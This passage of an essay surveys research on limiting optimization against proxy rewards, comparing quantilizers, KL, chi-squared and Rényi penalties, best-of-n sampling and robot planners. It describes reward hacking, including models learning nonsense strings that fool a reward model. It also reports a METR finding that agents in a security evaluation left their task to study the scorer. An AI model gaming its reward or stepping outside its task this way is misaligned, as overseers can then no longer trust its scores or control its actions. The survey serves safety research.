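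The maximizers optimized the proxies, so the car stayed on its hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers got better true results than the maximizers in all three games. A quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation only in Hopper, and only with a q of 0.01, which leaves about 38 games to learn from. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

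The clearest gain came in Hopper, which is not what the theory predicted. The cost bound assumes that hidden effects can only be harmful, and of the three games this is true only of Pinball, so no guarantee holds in Hopper. Carey's explanation is that the Hopper games with the most forward lean were also better games, so leaning was a good proxy within the range of human play, though a terrible one outside it. The networks also learned from a limited sample of human play and copied it imperfectly, so Carey tested only an approximation of a quantilizer.

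### Three measures of distance

Work on language models has mostly limited optimization in another way, by measuring how far a system has moved from its starting point, the reference model. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton did the best-known early study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated one large reward model as the truth, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimized language models against the smaller ones. They then plotted true quality against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in true quality followed the curve

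d × (α − β × d)

where α is how fast quality rises at first and β is how fast errors in the proxy catch up. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and at d = α/β the system is no better than when it started.

KL divergence is one of several ways to summarize the ratio of the system's probability of producing each output to the reference model's. It averages the logarithm of this ratio over the system's outputs, while the chi-squared distance averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the largest ratio, which is 1/q.

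The table compares these measures in the charity example, with the careful human as the reference. The KL-penalty rule is the one described earlier, which weights the score and the penalty equally. The chi-squared-penalty rule uses the expected score minus half the chi-squared distance.

| Rule | KL divergence | Chi-squared distance | Largest ratio | Chance of a fabricated emergency | Expected funds |
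|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the human | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 5.10 |
| 0.3-quantilizer | 1.20 | 2.33 | 3.33 | 0.33% | 8.34 |
| Best rule with a chi-squared penalty | 1.22 | 2.41 | 6.99 | 0.70% | 8.42 |
| Best rule with a KL penalty | 1.39 | 12.2 | 100 | 10% | 8.78 |
| Maximizer | 6.91 | 999 | 1000 | 100% | 12 |

The middle three rules have similar KL divergences because the logarithm shrinks a ratio of 100 to 4.6. The chi-squared distance counts that ratio as 100, so a rule penalized for this distance makes the emergency only seven times as likely.

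Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use a family of measures that includes versions of all three. The Rényi divergence of order α is

(1/(α − 1)) × log(average of ratio^(α − 1)).

Rényi divergence approaches KL divergence as its order approaches 1. At order 2, it is the logarithm of the average ratio between the two distributions' probabilities, which is another way of writing the chi-squared distance. As the order grows without limit, the divergence approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio.

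Zhang and colleagues also work out the highest-scoring rule under a limit on each measure. It drops every output that scores below some cutoff t, and gives the others a ratio proportional to

(score − t)^(1/(α − 1)).

At order 2, the ratio rises linearly with the score. As the order increases, the exponent shrinks toward zero, and in the limit every output above the cutoff has the same ratio regardless of its score. This limit is the quantilizer, the strictest rule on a scale where the KL penalty is the most lenient.

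### More candidates, worse answers

Many developers limit optimization only through the number of candidates they draw. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study the hacking threshold, the point beyond which drawing more candidates keeps raising the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. They prove that for best-of-n and several similar rules, the true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. If it rises at first and falls later, there is therefore a single best amount of selection.

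One study compared best-of-n with two variants. In soft best-of-n, the system draws n candidates and picks one at random, with odds that grow exponentially with the score. When a setting called λ is zero, all candidates are equally likely, and when it is high, the system nearly always picks the top one. In best-of-Poisson, the system draws a random number of candidates, one plus a number from a Poisson distribution, and keeps the best. This comes very close to the rule that gets the highest expected score for a given KL divergence. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its divergence is never more than 0.007 above the minimum for the same expected score.

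Soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson both limit the largest ratio, as best-of-n does. The limit is n for soft best-of-n and the average number of draws for best-of-Poisson.

In one experiment, Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, wrote 60,000 responses to a single prompt, and another small model scored them to give a proxy reward. Khalaf and colleagues defined the true reward to equal the proxy everywhere except in a top slice of the scores, where it fell as the proxy rose. When the slice was the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ had about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 candidates. The gap appears this early because, with 50 candidates, best-of-n has a 92% chance of picking from that slice. The test favors any rule that avoids the very top, since the researchers put the fault there.

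A more realistic experiment used 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. A reward model trained on human preferences stood in for the true reward, and Khalaf and colleagues trained much smaller proxy models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons it had labelled, sometimes with 25% noise in the labels. When the true reward rose and then fell as optimization increased, all three methods reached the peak if properly tuned. With some proxies, optimization lowered the true reward from the start, so the best λ was zero, which means copying the reference model.

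Developers need the true rewards for a sample of outputs to find the threshold. Their proxy may agree well with the true reward across all outputs and still mislead them, because the threshold depends on the outputs that the rule currently favors. Selection stops helping once higher proxy scores among those outputs no longer come with higher true rewards.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, found the same rise and fall on exam questions, where true quality is whether the answer is correct. Three language models, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, each wrote 4,096 answers to every question in three sets covering school maths, competition maths, and multiple-choice maths and chemistry. Four reward models scored the answers. As the number of candidates grew from 1 to 1,024, accuracy improved at first under every rule. Best-of-n and its soft version then typically lost accuracy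 while the reward model's scores kept climbing. A rule with a chi-squared penalty avoided this decline, but its accuracy leveled off early, missing gains that were available where the reward model was reliable.

Hsu and colleagues therefore propose a rule that adjusts to each question based on how the scores bunch near the maximum. If many candidates score close to the maximum, it moves toward the chi-squared rule, and if few do, it moves toward the exponential one. In their tests it reached a higher peak than the chi-squared rule without the later decline. But the adjustment uses only the proxy's scores, so it can't detect whether the top ones are mistaken, and the estimate of this bunching is noisy with fewer than about 50 candidates.

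### Scores with extreme values

The KL penalty can fail however small its budget is, a problem that Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso called catastrophic Goodhart in 2024. If the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that scores become less likely only slowly as they get more extreme, then for any KL budget and any target score, some system within the budget has an average proxy score above the target.

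Suppose that, before optimization, one output in a million scores 1,000 and one in a trillion scores 1,000,000. Raising the one-in-a-million output to 1% of what the system produces takes a KL divergence of about 0.08 and adds 10 to the average score. With the same KL divergence, the system could instead produce the one-in-a-trillion output 0.39% of the time and add about 3,900. Producing a rarer output equally often takes more KL divergence, but in this example the score rises much faster. If the extreme scores are mistakes by the reward model, a small KL divergence is enough for the system to produce those mistakes far more often. If no output could become more than 10 times as likely as before, the system could produce the rarest output only once in 100 billion times, which would add 0.00001 to the average score.

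Best-of-n avoids this failure because it has such a limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that its Rényi divergence from the reference model is at most log n and that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, its average score grows no faster than a power of log n. The theorem limits the proxy's score but doesn't guarantee true quality, which often declined in the experiments of Khalaf and Hsu.

In their own experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared penalties used during training. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with reinforcement learning, using an even smaller reward model as the proxy and a stronger one to measure the true score. Ordinary reward models' scores have fairly light tails, so the researchers created heavy ones by raising each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. Under a KL penalty, the proxy score generally kept rising as the language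 model moved away from its starting point, while the true score rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the true score usually rose and leveled off.

They also tried an attack in which a model learns to write strings of tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) that fool a reward model. Even nonsense strings can get very high scores. Here the heavy tails came from the reward model's weaknesses. The result was similar. Under a KL penalty, the reward model's score climbed while an independent model's score rose and then fell. Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4 kept the two scores moving together.

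The comparison is not quite even, because Zhang and colleagues gave every penalty the same weight, and a Rényi divergence of higher order is never smaller than the KL divergence for the same change. The stricter penalties may therefore have worked partly by keeping the model closer to its starting point. Raising scores to a power keeps their order, so it would make no difference to a quantilizer or to best-of-n, which use only the ranking.

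### Robots that plan against a learned score

A robot can also choose its movements by searching many possible plans and scoring each with a model trained on people's preferences. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured what happens when such a robot searches harder. Their planner starts from a policy that imitates recorded behavior, which gives it a baseline like a quantilizer's. At each step it makes 256 noisy versions of what the policy would do next, scores them, and carries out the first movement of their weighted average. A gentle search weights the plans nearly equally, while a hard search puts almost all the weight on the plan with the highest score.

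The table gives the true score from the simulator for some of the tasks, with the number of successful runs in brackets. The cheetah task involves a simulated running robot, and the others involve a robot arm.

| Method | Cheetah | Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator alone | 412 | 898 (10 of 10) | 898 (10 of 10) | 1111 (10 of 10) |
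| Equal weights, no search | 233 | 852 (10 of 10) | 852 (10 of 10) | 1051 (10 of 10) |
| Hard search with the learned score | 262 | 504 (11 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) |
| Hard search with chi-squared weights | 364 | 480 (5 of 10) | 211 (0 of 10) | 448 (7 of 10) |
| Chi-squared weights, calibrated | 357 | 840 (50 of 50) | 852 (50 of 50) | 959 (50 of 50) |
| Hard search with the true score | 980 | 1090 (10 of 10) | 1090 (10 of 10) | 1139 (10 of 10) |

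With the true score, hard search beats the imitator on all these tasks, so the losses come from the learned score. The human labels gave the worst result. Under hard search, the arm pulled at the air about 10 centimeters short of the handle, although the labels were accurate. Bakshi and Bose made them by comparing pairs of clips without knowing which was better. When they expressed a preference, it matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time, and the model trained on their labels predicted unseen comparisons correctly 97% of the time.

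The trouble seems to come from the 55 of 300 pairs that the person couldn't tell apart. With all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did just as well when Bakshi and Bose dropped 55 pairs at random. With only the pairs that the person had decided, it never opened the drawer, even when those pairs were in their true order. Hard search picks the top plan out of 256, so it has to get right the close calls that a person comparing clips can skip.

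The usual checks did not reveal the problem. A model trained on 500 synthetic labels for the drawer was right on 88% of unseen comparisons, but among the plans the search was choosing from, its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the truth. A learned score can therefore look accurate on recorded data and be almost useless for the plans a planner searches.

Bakshi and Bose also prove how much a planner can guarantee. Let σ be the spread (the standard deviation) of the learned score's errors across the proposed plans. An error that is the same for every plan doesn't matter, since it changes no choice. If the planner reweights the plans, its true gain is at least

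gain in the learned score − σ × √(chi-squared distance)

and no better guarantee is possible for someone who knows only σ. Suppose 256 plans have learned scores that follow a bell curve with a spread of 1, and σ is 0.2. Picking the single best plan gains about 2.8, but the square root of the distance is about 16, so the guarantee is 2.8 − 0.2 × 16 = −0.4. Sharing the weight among the best 64, as a 0.25-quantilizer would, guarantees 1.27 − 0.2 × 1.73, or about 0.92. With more plans, picking the single best gives an ever worse guarantee, because the distance grows faster than the top score.

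The best guarantee comes from the rule with a chi-squared penalty whose weight is matched to σ. If σ is at least as large as the spread of the learned scores, no search can guarantee a gain, and the robot should stay with its baseline.

The quantilizer's stronger assumptions allow more optimization in the charity example, where the hidden harm has a spread of about 32 and the funds' scores have a spread of about 2.5. Designers who knew only these spreads would have to copy the human. Designers who also know that the hidden effects are never good, and that the human's average harm is at most 1.1, can use a 0.7-quantilizer. The chi-squared penalty suits designers who know how large the errors typically are, while a limit on the largest ratio suits designers who know how much harm the baseline does on average.

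σ is also unknown in practice, so Bakshi and Bose estimated it by ranking 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and checking how often the learned score matched the rankings. The calibrated rule in the table uses this estimate. It succeeded in every run on the drawer and the plate, and with the human labels it did no search. Chi-squared weights without the calibration helped the arm little. At equal distances from the baseline, chi-squared and exponential weights had similar true results, so the chi-squared rule helps mainly by staying closer to the baseline.

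In most of these tests the simulator ranked the 100 pairs, but a robot in someone's kitchen couldn't use the simulator this way. When the person who had supplied the original labels ranked the pairs, the rule relied too heavily on the learned score, and the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other author's rankings, it opened the drawer every time. Correcting for ties fixed the problem with the original labeller's rankings, but people generally can't catch mistakes that the model learned from their own labels.

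More labels helped, particularly labels on the planner's own attempts. When Bakshi and Bose spent half of a 500-label budget on these, the true score under hard search rose from 504 to 834. They also tested best-of-n on single actions. With a scoring model trained on 500 pairs, taking the action the model rated highest out of 16 noisy ones scored 530 on the drawer, while taking one noisy action at random scored 755. With 2,000 pairs, best-of-n helped at every number of candidates they tried.

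These tests used small networks in simulated tasks, with ten runs in most cases and two human labellers, both of them researchers on the project. The planner also carries out an average of plans, unlike a quantilizer. The average of several ordinary plans can be a plan that nobody proposed, so limiting the ratios doesn't directly limit what the robot does.

### The cost of staying close

Google DeepMind judged in 2025 that limiting optimization would reduce performance too much. The robot experiments show how large the loss can be when the score is good. On the cheetah task, a planner that searched hard with the true score reached 980, while the imitator reached 412. In a window-opening task, hard search helped even with the learned score, and the calibrated rule lost some of that gain through caution. But on the drawer and plate tasks, the unlimited planner performed badly. Whether a limit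 reduces performance depends on how reliable the score is among the options the system would reach without the limit.

*iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) gives indirect evidence of a similar trade-off in image generators. The study used reinforcement learning to train Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model, to match its prompts more closely, and measured the variety of the images as well as the match. With two earlier training methods, images became cartoonish and over-saturated as the match score rose. The table shows results for prompts about animals doing things such as washing dishes. "Success on hard prompts" is the share of images that passed a fixed score on prompts the original model handled badly.

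| Method | Match to the prompt | Variety | Success on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance while generating, without retraining | 0.353 | 1.315 | 17.5% |
| Neupane and colleagues' method | 0.383 | 1.304 | 78.3% |
| DanceGRPO, a recent training method | 0.389 | 1.275 | 61.7% |

The method that kept the most variety did by far the worst on hard prompts, as expected if staying close to the original model means keeping its weaknesses. But the methods differ in other ways, and none of these comparisons varies the strength of a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The study also suggests that the trade-off between score and variety depends on how a developer limits the change. This kind of image generator starts from noise and cleans it up in steps, 20 in this study. Retraining only five of them preserved more variety than retraining all 20, at a similar score. Neupane and colleagues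 start by retraining a few steps and add more as training goes on.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a mathematical study of selection by a proxy, takes the opposite position from Google DeepMind. It argues that general-purpose AI systems need a principled limit on how far developers optimize them, because nobody can find in advance the point where optimization turns harmful. Khalaf and colleagues did find that point in their experiments, but only by using true scores. The two results are compatible, since developers can look for the point when they can measure what they care about, as with exam answers. If nobody has thought to measure a harm, the proxy score may still look good well after optimization has become harmful.

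Capable agents may also respond to a score in ways that none of these tests allowed. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a security evaluation had gone outside their task, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. A limit on how often a system picks each output would have to cover such actions too, and they would have to be rare in the reference behavior.

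### Harms and permissions that the tests leave out

In every experiment here, researchers can compute the true reward, but the quantilizer's guarantee is meant for cases where designers can't list the harms. Carey's pinball game comes closest, since the system never saw the penalty for trapping the ball, but Carey knew about the trick and chose the penalty himself. A system that lost true reward more slowly in these tests might still harm someone in a way that neither the proxy nor the true reward measures.

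Tests of this size would also miss most rare harms, just as a short record of the human's campaigns would. A one-in-a-thousand disaster would appear in the 128 test prompts that Zhang and colleagues used only about 12% of the time. Average true reward reasonably measures whether answers get worse, but it is a poor measure of the risk of events like the fabricated emergency, which a limit on the largest ratio is meant to guard against.

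None of the experiments addresses moral satisficing. They measure how much true reward a system produces, not whether it was permissible to produce less, and the systems in them have no free time to give up. Researchers could test some questions about permission. For example, they could ask an AI to plan Nadia's work and see whether it schedules the ordinary appeal when the better one would use up her weekend, and whether it still does so when it could write the better one alone overnight. This would show whether the AI treats the permission to do less as Nadia's or prefers easier work.

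El and Zou found that training language models to win over an audience also tended to increase disinformation, which the training never rewarded. They didn't try limiting the optimization. Someone could test how different limits affect this unmeasured harm by repeating the training with a KL penalty, a chi-squared penalty and a quantilizer. The three would be adjusted so that the resulting models won over the audience equally often, and the test would count the false claims each model makes.
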